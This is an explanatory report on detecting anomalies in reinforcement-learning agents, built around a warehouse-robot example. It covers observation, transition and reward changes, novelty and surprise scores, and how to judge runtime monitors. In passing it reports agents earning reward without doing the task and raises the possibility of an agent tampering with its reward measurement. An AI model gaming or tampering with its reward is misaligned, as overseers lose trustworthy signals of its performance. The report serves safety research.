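# Anomalies in What an Agent Sees and Anomalies in How the World Responds

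## The agent, its world and its monitor

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards for the results. Engineers use it to train robots, game players and control systems. After training, the agent may work in conditions that differ from its training conditions. For example, a camera may go out of focus, a floor may get a new coating, or someone may rewrite the rule that assigns rewards. Researchers in anomaly detection study how to notice these changes while the agent is running, and which of them justify interrupting it.

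### One step of the loop

The agent in this example is a robot that carries parcels through a warehouse. It has a camera and drives on wheels over a smooth floor. At the delivery bay, a scanner reads the label of each parcel and gives the robot one point.

The state is everything that is true of the warehouse at one instant, including the robot's position and speed, the locations of shelves and people, the grip of the floor, and the parcel on board. The robot receives only an observation, here a camera image, which shows part of the state. It then selects an action, which is a speed for each wheel. The warehouse moves to its next state, and the reward is one point if the scanner has registered a parcel and zero otherwise. The robot then receives a new image, and the cycle repeats.

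Cameras are noisy and wheels slip, so researchers describe this loop with probabilities. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, start from the joint probability of everything in one step, namely the state s, the observation o, the action a, the next state s′ and the reward r. They split it into five factors, in which the vertical bar means "given":

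p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

- p(s) is the probability of the starting situation, for instance where the staff parked the robot overnight. It is a separate ingredient only when a run begins. From then on, the current state is simply the next state of the step before.
- p(o | s) describes how a state turns into an observation. In the warehouse this is the work of the lens, the image sensor and the software that compresses the picture.
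- p(a | s, o) describes how the agent picks an action. The s in this factor does not mean that the robot can see the whole warehouse. Its choice depends on the image and on whatever its program retains from earlier images.
- p(s′ | s, a) describes what an action does to the world. For a wheeled robot much of this comes down to grip: *Floor Friction Assessment from Robot Tire-Surface Interaction* (2026) measured slip as the gap between the speed the wheels imply and the speed of the robot's body, and found clearly different slip on five indoor surfaces.
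- p(r | s, a, s′) describes how the reward comes about. In the warehouse this is the scanner together with the rule that turns a scan into a point.

The formula assumes that, given the state and the action, the next state does not depend on the observation. A blurred image can send the robot into a shelf, but only through the wheel speeds the robot selects. The formula also assumes that, given the state, the action and the next state, the reward does not depend on the observation. This holds for the robot because the scanner responds to the parcel in the bay.

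Suppose that at the start of a run the aisle to the bay is clear with probability 0.8, the camera shows a clear aisle as clear with probability 0.95, and the robot then drives on with probability 0.9. Suppose too that it reaches the bay with probability 0.98 and the scanner credits the parcel with probability 0.99. The whole sequence has probability 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.98 × 0.99, or about 0.66. If the sequence later becomes rarer, that alone does not show which factor fell. An observation change alters p(o | s), a transition change alters p(s′ | s, a), and a reward change alters p(r | s, a, s′).

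The loop also distinguishes this problem from the better-known one of detecting odd inputs to an image classifier. A classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't affect the next. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) points out that an agent's policy helps to generate its future inputs. A robot that takes a wrong turn sees the wrong aisle from then on, so a small fault can lead to many unusual but accurate images.

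### Policy and world model

The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It assigns a probability to each available action, given the current observation and any memory of earlier ones. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the network's parameters and aims to maximize the expected return, which is the sum of future rewards, discounted by a factor γ per step. With γ = 0.99, a point that arrives 100 steps later counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, of a point now. Training therefore favors policies that earn the warehouse robot its rewards sooner, even though nobody specified speed as a goal.

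In model-free reinforcement learning, the agent improves its policy directly from interacting with the environment. Model-based reinforcement learning adds a world model, a learned model that predicts the next observation or state, and often the reward, from the history and the action. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) finds no consensus on what a world model should predict or how to build one. It traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry "working models" of the world in their minds.

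*Exploring the Potential of World Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Bosch and colleagues, 2023) gives a stricter definition. Its world model compresses observations into an internal state, predicts how that state changes under an action, and can decode the state back into an observation. It does this with three learned distributions. The prediction model gives the next internal state from the previous one and the action, before any new image arrives. The representation model also uses the new image, and the observation model reconstructs the image from the internal state. Many versions add an output for the reward. In the warehouse, the prediction model corresponds roughly to p(s′ | s, a), the observation model to p(o | s), and the reward output to the scanner and its rule. The correspondence is loose because the internal state is whatever compression the training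 found useful and need not match the real state.

Researchers disagree about whether a world model needs the decoding part. According to the Shanghai team, the AI researcher Yann LeCun holds that reconstructing pixels wastes capacity on irrelevant visual detail. The team agrees that exact pixels should not be the goal, but considers reconstruction a good way to trace what the compression has lost.

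Training with a world model repeats a cycle. The agent acts in the real environment, and the training program records the observations, actions and rewards. The program fits the world model to that record, then runs the policy inside the model, which supplies the next states and rewards, and adjusts the policy towards actions with a higher predicted return. The agent then uses the improved policy in the real environment, which produces new data for the next cycle. Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) names as an influential early example, combined real experience, model learning and planning in this way around 1990. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber extended the approach to raw video frames, compressing each frame to 32 numbers and training a second network to predict how the numbers change.

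Training inside a model is attractive because a robot can crash a thousand times without damaging anything. The model is also useful after training, because a monitor can compare its prediction for each step with what happens.

### What a monitor does and how to judge it

A monitor is a program that reads the agent's data stream and raises an alarm when a score passes a threshold. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) contrasts monitoring with proving a policy correct before deployment. Monitoring gives weaker guarantees but can handle larger systems, and an alarm lets a person halt the policy and step in.

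*Progress Probes $P^2$* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the idea with a score function, which takes everything the robot has observed and done up to step t and returns one number. The number is larger the more the run departs from normal, successful ones. The detection time is the first step at which the score exceeds a threshold δ, or infinity if it never does. Lowering δ brings earlier alarms but more false ones. Choosing δ doesn't require examples of faults. Mittag and colleagues, for example, fit their detectors on clean runs and set most of the thresholds at a high percentile of the clean scores.

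Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare scores without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal moments wrongly flagged, at every possible threshold. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) explains that the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case (here, an anomalous moment) scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one (a normal moment). Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

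For example, three anomalous moments with scores 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 and four normal moments with scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 form 3 × 4 = 12 pairs. The anomalous 0.9 is higher than all four normal scores, while 0.6 and 0.4 are each higher than all except 0.7. The anomalous score is therefore higher in 10 of the 12 pairs, which gives an AUROC of about 0.83. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves an equivalent formula, in which the AUROC is one minus the average false-alarm rate when the threshold is set at each anomalous score in turn. The rates in the example are 1/4, 1/4 and 0, which average 1/6 and again give 0.83. McDermott and colleagues also show that correcting any one mistake between neighbouring scores raises the AUROC by the same amount, wherever in the ranking the mistake sits. That suits an abstract comparison of methods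 better than it suits a warehouse manager, who has to run the monitor at one particular threshold.

At a threshold of 0.5, the monitor in the example catches two of the three anomalous moments and wrongly flags one normal moment in four, a false-alarm rate of 25%. The meaning of a false-alarm rate depends on what is counted. Mittag and colleagues count individual moments, whereas Bhardwaj and colleagues measure the share of successful runs that set off the alarm at least once. The two rates can differ greatly. If each step of a 500-step run had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 39% of clean runs would contain at least one.

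The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on what people do when an alarm sounds. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) calculated this limit for simulated robot arms that stop at each alarm, reset and try again. An alarm saves time if the run was going to fail, but otherwise wastes a reset and another attempt. Even a detector that spotted every failure immediately would do more harm than having no monitor if its false-alarm rate exceeded 2.0–3.3%. The limit falls as failures become rarer, because there is less time to save. However, the calculation counts only time and resets. Where a missed failure can injure someone, it would be sensible for a warehouse to accept more interruptions.

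Detection delay is the number of steps between the start of an anomaly and the alarm. The AUROC does not measure it. If the three anomalous scores arrive in the order 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, the alarm comes one step late with a threshold of 0.5 and two steps late with a threshold of 0.8. If they arrive in the reverse order, both delays are zero, but the AUROC is still 0.83.

Published delays also need careful comparison, because authors treat missed anomalies differently. Mittag and colleagues treat a run without an alarm as if the alarm had come at the last step. Bhardwaj and colleagues measure detection time from the start of the run and average only over the failed runs in which the alarm sounded. Suppose an anomaly begins 333 steps before the end of each run, and a monitor catches it after five steps in half the runs and misses it in the rest. The mean delay is 169 steps if the misses are counted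 as alarms at the last step, and 5 steps if they are left out.

A late alarm may also come when the run can no longer be saved. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restored saved moments from 66 failed runs and replayed them with different responses. Only 14 of the runs had a restored moment from which simply carrying on would probably still succeed. When they also allowed a scripted recovery move, the number rose to 34.

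Mittag and colleagues score a detector on whether it notices a fault they injected, while Bhardwaj and colleagues score theirs against whether the robot goes on to fail its task. Of the differences between the two groups, this one matters most for safety, because a detector could do perfectly on the injected faults and still be of little use as a warning if most of those faults did no harm.

### Unsafe behaviour

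Behaviour is unsafe if it breaches a stated safety limit. Suppose the warehouse robot's limit is a speed of half a metre per second within two metres of a person. Earning less reward or failing to deliver a parcel is not in itself unsafe.

| What happens | Reward | Delivery | Speed limit near people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot waits for a person to pass, then delivers | Somewhat lower, because it comes later | Made | Kept |
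| The battery dies in an empty aisle | None | Failed | Kept |
| The robot races past a person and delivers early | High | Made | Breached |
| Dust on the scanner leaves a delivered parcel uncredited | None | Made | Kept |

The usual formal tool is the constrained Markov decision process, which tracks harm separately from reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) defines it as a problem in which each step carries a cost as well as a reward, and the agent must maximise expected reward while keeping expected total cost below a threshold d. In the warehouse, each step above the speed limit near a person could cost one unit. Because the constraint applies to an average over runs, a policy can satisfy it and still exceed d on a particular afternoon, and a monitor has to deal with such cases.

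Even in a simple simulation, agents can earn reward without completing their task. In *JaxRobotarium*, Jain, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained teams of four wheeled robots on a warehouse task that pays one point for each package loaded and three for each package delivered. Teams trained with one of the four algorithms delivered nothing but earned 3.9 points on average, about what they would earn if each robot loaded one package. The reward did not penalize collisions, but none occurred because a separate controller adjusted the wheel commands to keep the robots apart.

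Task success is an equally poor guide. In *SafeStage*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four robot-arm policies on 97 simulated tasks. In one, the arm has to move a coffee can onto a plate with a bottle standing on the can. An arm that simply lifts the can completes the task but knocks over the bottle. Across all tasks, 33.74% of runs succeeded but only 9.84% succeeded safely, so about seven in ten successes were unsafe. The team built every task to include a direct but unsafe route to the goal, so this proportion does not carry over to ordinary work, but it does show that a success counter can miss most of the violations.

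A low violation count can mislead in the opposite direction. In Luo and colleagues' tests, the policy that left the fewest hazards at the end of a task also completed the fewest tasks, possibly because it seldom got as far as putting anything down. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by dividing violations by the number of times a safety rule applied, such as each time a robot grasps an object. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) sorts every run into safe success, unsafe success, safe failure or unsafe failure, which distinguishes a robot that stalls harmlessly from one that fails and does damage.

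The central question is which kind of anomaly predicts unsafe behaviour: a change in how the agent's observations arise, in what its actions do, or in how its reward is computed. A related question is how to tell whether an odd reward comes from a badly specified reward rule or from an agent that has tampered with the measurement.

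## Three things that can change: observations, transitions and rewards

Each of the three changes alters one factor in the formula for one step of the loop, while what that factor is conditioned on stays the same.

- In an observation change, the same state now produces different observations, so p(o | s) is different. Grease on the warehouse robot's lens has this effect. The aisle is as clear as ever, but the probability that the image shows it as clear falls from 0.95 to, say, 0.6.
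- In a transition change, the same action in the same state now has different consequences, so p(s′ | s, a) is different. On a wet floor, a braking command that used to stop the robot within 0.2 metres lets it slide for 0.5 metres.
- In a reward change, the same state, action and outcome now yield a different reward, so p(r | s, a, s′) is different. Suppose the scanner develops a fault and credits parcels that are missing. An empty bay used to pay nothing, and now it pays a point on one visit in ten.

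Knock-on effects do not count as separate changes. A wet floor may halve the robot's deliveries, and so its reward, but the reward rule is unchanged because the scanner still gives one point per parcel.

Wibowo and colleagues made each change separately in a simulated grid of 30 by 30 cells, where an agent that sees only its surroundings has to reach a goal. For the observation change, they shifted the agent's view by one cell in both directions. For the transition change, they made stationary obstacles move one cell per step. For the reward change, they raised the penalty for each move from 0.0001 to 0.1 points, and cut both the penalty for hitting an obstacle and the reward for reaching the goal from 10 points to 1. A 30-move trip to the goal went from earning almost 10 points to losing about 2.

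The formula's other two factors can also change. Staff may start parking the robot in a different corner overnight, which changes p(s) but none of the world's rules. Engineers may also round the numbers in the robot's neural network more coarsely to save memory, which changes p(a | s, o) and therefore the agent itself.

### What belongs to the state

These definitions work only once someone has decided what the state includes. If it includes everything about the warehouse, it includes the grip of the floor. A spill then changes the state but not the laws of physics, so the transitions never change.

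Most researchers avoid this by including fewer quantities in the state. They include those that vary during training and affect what happens next or the agent's reward, such as position, speed and load. Conditions that stay constant during training, such as gravity or the grip of a dry floor, become part of the transition rule. Danesh and Fern (2021) follow this convention in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* when they alter a simulator's physical parameters and call the result a change in dynamics.

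*A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021) includes more in the state. In its version of CartPole, a standard test in which a cart has to keep a pole upright, the world state includes gravity, the mass of the cart and the length of the pole as well as the cart's position and speed. Neither choice is wrong, but leaving those three quantities out suits a monitor better. A robot that has driven only on dry floors has learned what its commands do on dry floors, and the monitor should check whether they still have the same effects. If training had also included wet floors, wetness would be one of the varying quantities in the state, and a spill would change the state but not the rules.

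### Competing vocabularies

Danesh and Fern separate "sensor-injected" anomalies, which corrupt observations before they reach the policy, from "dynamics-injected" ones. Haider and colleagues (2023) called the second kind "semantic". Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, objected that this left no good name for the first kind. They proposed "sensory anomaly" for one that changes the observations but not the environment's dynamics, and "semantic anomaly" for one that changes the transition function.

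Their test environments show the difference by adding the same noise in two places. In one set, the simulator computes the next state and adds noise only to the copy that the agent sees. In the other, it adds noise to the state before computing the next one, so the error becomes part of the world and carries over into later steps.

The two categories, observation and transition anomalies, leave out reward changes, even though the same paper's formal decision process includes a reward function. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) adopts the same categories. A safety case built on them could therefore cover both and still omit the faulty scanner. Wibowo and colleagues include reward changes, since their five kinds of shift correspond to the five factors of the formula.

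Boult and colleagues instead ask how much a situation differs from everything the agent has met. They define three kinds of novelty. A world novelty is a state of the world that differs by more than a threshold from every state the agent has been through, whether or not the agent stored those states. An observation novelty passes the same test after the sensors have turned the states into observations. An agent novelty is an input that the agent's program marks as new or cannot match to anything in its stored knowledge.

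The three can change separately. Boult and colleagues call a novelty "imperceptible" if the world is new but the observation is not, and "faux" if only the observation is new, as when a transmission error garbles the picture of a familiar scene. They measure harm separately as regret, which is the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best action, and they call a novelty with almost no regret "managed". Measuring harm separately is helpful because a strange event may or may not be damaging.

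In *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023) define novelty as the difference between two environments, regardless of when it arises or who encounters it. They object to defining it by an agent's experience because two agents would then face the same novelty only if their histories were identical, which would make the agents hard to compare. They distinguish changes to an environment's dynamics from changes to its scenario generator, the part that sets the starting conditions and the measure of performance. None of the transformations they list is specific to the agent's sensors.

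Applied to the warehouse, the four vocabularies give these labels:

| Event | Nasvytis and colleagues | Wibowo and colleagues | Boult and colleagues | Molineaux and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grease on the lens | Sensory anomaly | Observation-mechanism shift | Observation novelty without world novelty | No class of its own |
| Wet floor after training on a dry one | Semantic anomaly | Transition-dynamics shift | World novelty | Change to the dynamics |
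| Scanner credits missing parcels | No class of its own | Reward-mechanism shift | No class of its own | Change to the scenario generator, if the scanner's count is the performance measure |
| Robot enters an aisle it has never visited, with all rules unchanged | None | None | World novelty, if the aisle is different enough | None |

A laboratory comparing ten robots needs the environment-based view, so that all ten face the same test. A monitor on a single robot has only that robot's data, so its scores depend on what that robot has experienced. The three changes are environment-based, so a wet floor is a transition change whether or not any robot notices it.

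### Why "semantic" has several meanings

The word "semantic" comes from image classification, where it refers to labels. In the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a semantic anomaly is an input from a class that was absent in training. In the survey's example, a program has to detect anything other than a hot dog, so a steak or a cat is a semantic anomaly. A sensory anomaly belongs to the same class as the training data but looks different, for example because it has a different visual style. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) still uses "semantic shift" for new classes.

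Nasvytis and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's data has no class labels, so they adapted the terms by analogy, replacing labels with the environment's dynamics. The same change can therefore be a semantic anomaly in one usage but not in the other. A dog in the aisle is a semantic anomaly for an image classifier that has never seen dogs, but it need not change any transition rule. A thin film of water is a semantic anomaly for the robot because it changes the dynamics, even though a classifier may not flag the image.

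In robotics, "semantic anomaly" has a third meaning. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023) uses the term for an unusual combination of ordinary things, such as a truck carrying traffic lights. A car's vision system may detect the lights correctly but misinterpret them, because they are switched off and being transported for installation. A detection rate for "semantic anomalies" therefore means little unless the reader knows which of the three meanings applies.

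### A changed rule or an unfamiliar state

The last row of the table describes a case that many papers also call novelty. Suppose someone leaves a door open and the robot rolls into a loading dock that it never saw in training. The dock is an unfamiliar state, but the camera, wheels and scanner all work as before, and no rule has changed.

Wibowo and colleagues count something as a shift only if one of the mechanisms that generate the data has changed. It is not a shift when an agent visits different places because its policy has improved, or when an agent that learned from a fixed set of recordings encounters situations outside them. Obstacles moving one cell per step under a fixed rule don't count as a shift either, even though the scene differs at every step. There would be a shift if they started to move at random or two cells at a time.

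Returning to a familiar place can distinguish the two cases, at least in principle. If the robot drives back from the dock to its usual aisle and the braking command again stops it within 0.2 metres, the rules it learned still hold there. On a wet floor, the command fails even in the aisle where the robot practised it. An unfamiliar state calls for caution because the agent lacks knowledge, whereas after a rule changes, some of what the agent knows is false, even about places it knows well.

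Boult and colleagues make a similar comparison in their CartPole example. They place two versions of the world in the same observed position, apply the same action, and take the squared difference between the observations that follow, averaged over a run. Two runs in the same world score zero wherever the pole starts, so a new starting position is not a novelty. For a single braking command in the warehouse, the measure would give (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.09 between the wet floor and the dry one, and zero for a new starting point on the dry floor. In effect, it measures transition change. But their general definition allows other measures of difference, and the loading dock would be new under one that compared floor plans, so "novelty" can refer to either kind of change within their framework.

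Changed transitions and unfamiliar states often occur together. One of the faults that Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) simulated in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* multiplies every movement by a constant factor, up to 2.5, and the altered movements soon carry the agent into states it never met in training. But an agent can also end up in unfamiliar states while each single transition is still perfectly predictable. A monitor that checks only transitions would miss this, so they built a separate score for it.

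A poor prediction doesn't prove that a rule has changed, either. A world model trained without data from the dock may mispredict how the robot moves on the dock's ramp. Conversely, a rule can change without affecting the robot's data, for example when new flooring is laid in a locked storeroom that the robot never enters.

### Hard cases

A stuck motor. The robot's program commands a left turn, but the motor repeats the previous command and the robot goes straight on. The laws of motion are intact, so it is tempting to say that the action changed and the world did not. The answer depends on what the letter a stands for. Mittag and colleagues take it to be the command that the robot's log records, since a standard log would not show what the motor really did. If e is the action the motor carries out, the transition rule as the agent experiences it is

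p(s′ | s, a) = Σₑ p(s′ | s, e) · p(e | s, a)

where the sum runs over all the actions the motor might carry out. In a healthy robot, e always equals a. Suppose a left turn that the motor carries out succeeds with probability 0.98, and that the motor now repeats the previous "straight on" 30% of the time. A commanded left turn then succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.98, or about 0.69. The same command in the same state has different consequences, so a stuck motor is a transition change.

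The literature mostly agrees, with some inconsistencies. According to *DEEDEE* (2025), a paper on fast anomaly detection, Haider and colleagues also produced semantic anomalies by corrupting the agent's actions. Wibowo and colleagues define *a* as the executed action in their general definition, but when they classify noise added after the policy chooses an action, they treat *a* as the command and count the noise as a transition change. Mittag and colleagues list actuator faults separately from changed dynamics, which makes sense for a repair crew because a broken motor and a wet floor need different fixes. A fault that acts before the program issues its command, such as coarser rounding, is a change in the agent.

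Mittag and colleagues simulate a slow data link by replacing each observation with the one from up to ten steps earlier. Each delayed image is a real picture of the warehouse and looks normal by itself. If the robot moves at half a metre per second and receives ten images a second, a delay of five steps shows it where it was a quarter of a metre ago. This is an observation change because the floor and wheels behave as before, but the robot now receives an outdated picture in each state. The formula doesn't fully cover this case because it makes an observation depend only on the current state. A delayed observation depends on an earlier state, so a full description needs p(o | s, earlier states). A delay between the command and the wheels would be a transition change, for the same reason as the stuck motor.

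In that simulation, the delay affects only the recorded data, after the agent has finished its run, so the agent never acts on outdated observations. A real robot would act on them, so the delay would also change where it goes.

Wibowo and colleagues treat the colour of a wall as part of the initial state, because it is a feature of the scene from the start of the run and the camera works as it always did. The shorter list of state variables leaves out wall colour, because paint affects neither what an action does nor what reward it earns. On that list, new paint is an observation change, since the same state now produces a different image. This reading also fits the 2025 safety review, which counts a switch from day to night driving as a sensory shift. Its drawback is that observation changes then include cases where the sensor isn't broken, such as new paint, which cleaning the lens won't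 fix.

Wibowo and colleagues sorted eleven selected studies and found none that tested an observation change. Under the shorter list, one of these studies would count as such a test because it altered the background colours in two simulated tasks.

Wibowo and colleagues treat lighting that changes during a run as part of the transition dynamics, because the scene itself evolves from step to step. But if moving shadows affect only the image, the argument about paint applies to them too, and adding them after training under steady light is an observation change. For a solar-powered robot, shade would slow charging, so light would belong in the state and a new pattern of moving shade would be a transition change.

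During training, a forklift driver gave way to the robot at a crossing nine times out of ten, but now does so only half the time. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023) describes a list of eight kinds of novelty from a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA, with separate entries for the behaviour and the goals of other agents. Wibowo and colleagues note that the classification depends on whose viewpoint one takes. In a joint model of robot and driver, the driver's policy has changed. From the robot's viewpoint, the driver is part of the world that responds to its actions, and entering the crossing now leads to a near miss more often than before, so this is a transition change. If the driver kept the old habits but turned up in a different aisle, the robot would face an unfamiliar state under the same transition rules.

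Nasvytis and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that has trained in ordinary weather and then encounters a hailstorm. Ice disturbs its camera images and also makes the road slippery. One event can therefore change two factors at once, in this case observations and transitions, and a correct description includes both.

A single glitch does not necessarily mean that the observation rule, p(o | s), has changed. Suppose the robot's camera has always lost one frame in 10,000. A blank image is then a rare result of an unchanged rule, and on a day with 10,000 frames the chance of at least one is about 63%. If a plug works loose and the camera begins to lose one frame in 20, p(o | s) has changed, although each fault is as brief as before. An observation change can also be brief, as when steam fogs the lens for one minute, so duration does not determine whether the rule has changed.

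A single blank frame could come from chance or a loose plug, so it is reasonable to call an isolated event a glitch until it recurs. Lasting observation changes also differ in whether their errors resemble one another from one step to the next. Nasvytis and colleagues point out that a smudge on a lens causes a series of systematic errors, whereas most earlier test environments drew fresh, unrelated noise at every step.

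## Novelty and surprise as measurements

A monitor cannot directly observe causes such as grease on the lens, a wet floor or a faulty scanner. Most of the scores it can compute from its data measure either novelty or surprise. A novelty score measures how much an observation or state, taken by itself, differs from the training data. A surprise score measures how far an event departs from a prediction based on the history and the action.

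*Novelty or Surprise?* (Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2013) says that many researchers use "novelty" and "surprise" interchangeably, and argues that detecting them requires different mechanisms. Detecting novelty requires a memory of past experience, while detecting surprise requires a predictor and a way to compare its predictions with events. Someone who presses the unlock button on a key fob and finds the car door still locked is surprised, although a locked door is not novel. *Novelty is not surprise* (Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of the reverse, a kitchen without its fridge, which is novel but unsurprising to someone who knew that the fridge was going for repair.

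### Novelty scores

If an agent can be in only a few states, a monitor can count visits. Xu and colleagues use the score

N(s) = −ln [(C(s) + 1) / (t + K)]

where C(s) is the number of visits to state s, t is the total number of steps and K is the number of possible states. With 11 states and 100 steps, a state with 40 visits scores 1.0 and a state with none scores 4.7.

Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so a monitor that reads images has to measure similarity instead. Four common scores for an input x are:

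- Mahalanobis distance: (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ), where μ is the mean of the training data and Σ is their covariance matrix. For a single number, this is the squared number of standard deviations from the mean.
- Negative log density: −ln p̂(x), where p̂ is an estimate of how densely the training data cover the region around x.
- Reconstruction error: ‖x − d(e(x))‖², where a network e compresses the input and a network d tries to restore it. Both have trained only on normal data.
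- Random network distillation: ‖ĥ(x) − h(x)‖², where h is a network with fixed random weights and ĥ is a network trained to imitate it.

The Mahalanobis distance accounts for how measurements normally move together. Suppose the robot's wheel speed and motor current each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If both are 2 above their means, the squared distance is about 4.2. If the current is 2 above and the speed 2 below, as might happen when a wheel jams, it is 80. *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) applies the distance to the features that a policy network computes just before it chooses an action. The method fits a separate mean and covariance for each action and keeps the smallest distance. If the features are normally distributed, a chi-squared table gives the alarm threshold.

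Mittag and colleagues note a weakness in each score: the Mahalanobis distance assumes a roughly elliptical cloud of data, density estimates get worse as the number of measurements grows, and a compressing network can sometimes restore unfamiliar inputs too well.

In random network distillation, the random network's output has no meaning, but it is a fixed function of the input, so a second network can learn to imitate it wherever there is data. On other inputs, the two outputs tend to differ. Burda, Edwards and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018). They trained the imitating network on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, and its error on new images of that digit fell as they included more examples of it. In principle, a powerful enough training method could copy the random network everywhere, which would make the error,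 and so the novelty score, zero for every input. The digit test suggests that ordinary training does not generalize that far.

### Surprise scores

Let ŝ′ be the world model's prediction of the next state. The simplest surprise score is the squared prediction error, ‖s′ − ŝ′‖². If the model outputs probabilities, a monitor can use the negative log-likelihood, −ln p(s′ | s, a), also known as surprisal. An event with probability 0.5 scores 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 scores 4.6.

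Squared error is a special case of surprisal, as Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) explain in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. If the model predicts a normal distribution with the same standard deviation σ everywhere, then

−ln p(s′ | s, a) = ‖s′ − ŝ′‖² / (2σ²) + constant

and both scores rank events in the same order. The rankings can differ when the predicted spread varies. An error of 10 centimetres is ordinary on a bumpy ramp where the model predicts a spread of 10 centimetres, but extreme on a smooth floor where it predicts a spread of one.

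Bayesian surprise measures how much an observation changes a set of beliefs. Barto and colleagues attribute this definition to Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, between the beliefs after and before the observation:

Σ P(M | D) · log₂ [P(M | D) / P(M)]

Here D is the observation and the sum runs over hypotheses M about the world. Suppose a monitor assigns probability 0.9 to a dry floor and 0.1 to a wet one, and a braking robot overshoots 5% of the time on a dry floor and 90% on a wet one. One overshoot raises the probability of a wet floor to 0.67, and the Bayesian surprise is 1.35 bits. A second raises the probability to 0.97, with a surprise of 0.43 bits. A third yields only 0.03 bits, even though the floor is still wet, because the monitor already assigns a high probability to a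 wet floor.

An event can also have high surprisal and no Bayesian surprise. If the camera loses one frame in 10,000 whatever the floor is like, a blank frame has a surprisal of 13.3 bits and leaves both probabilities unchanged. But if a plug has come loose and the monitor has no hypothesis about plugs, every further blank frame will also have zero Bayesian surprise.

*Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which the beliefs are about the current situation. The method compares the world model's distribution over its internal state with and without the latest image. Despite the paper's title, this is a surprise score in this report's terms.

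### A numerical example

In a simple example, the world's state is a single number that follows the rule s′ = 0.9s + a + noise, where the noise has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. During training the agent varied its actions, and the states it visited had mean 0 and standard deviation 1. All these quantities are normally distributed, and the world model has learned the rule exactly. With a = 0, three possible moves score as follows.

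| Move | Predicted next state | Novelty of the new state (Mahalanobis) | Prediction error, in standard deviations | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −1.3 |
| 5 to 4.5 | 4.5 | 20.25 | 0 | −1.4 |
| 0.5 to −0.5 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 9.5 | 43.7 |

(Surprisal can be negative here because the probability density of a continuous quantity can exceed 1.)

The move from 5 to 4.5 ends far outside the familiar range, so a novelty score flags it, but a surprise score does not because the rule predicts the move exactly. The jump from 0.5 to −0.5 starts and ends in ordinary states but misses the prediction by 9.5 standard deviations, so only the surprise score flags it.

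This separation disappears if the monitor applies a novelty score to whole transitions, as Mittag and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector can. By the rules of probability,

−ln p(s, a, s′) = −ln p(s, a) − ln p(s′ | s, a)

so the density score of a transition is the novelty of the starting state and action plus the surprisal of the result. If the training actions were independent of the state, the squared Mahalanobis distance of the whole transition would be 25 for the move from 5 and 90.5 for the jump. Both are large, and the total alone does not reveal whether an unfamiliar start or an unexpected result produced it.

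The example also assumed a perfect model. A real model would have almost no training data near 5, since fewer than one training state in a million lies that far from the mean. Suppose its predictions level off at 2.7 for every state above 3. The move from 5 to 4.5 then differs from the prediction by 1.8, or 18 standard deviations, even though the rule hasn't changed. Novelty can therefore produce surprise. Barto and colleagues suggest that it may always do so in an agent that constantly makes predictions, because the agent must have expected something else. The move from 5 under a perfect model is a counterexample, since a rule learned from familiar states can hold for unfamiliar ones.

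Poor extrapolation can also hide a real change. If the model predicts a standard deviation of 1 around state 5, where the true standard deviation is 0.1, an error of 0.95 is less than one predicted standard deviation and raises no alarm.

### Randomness and ignorance

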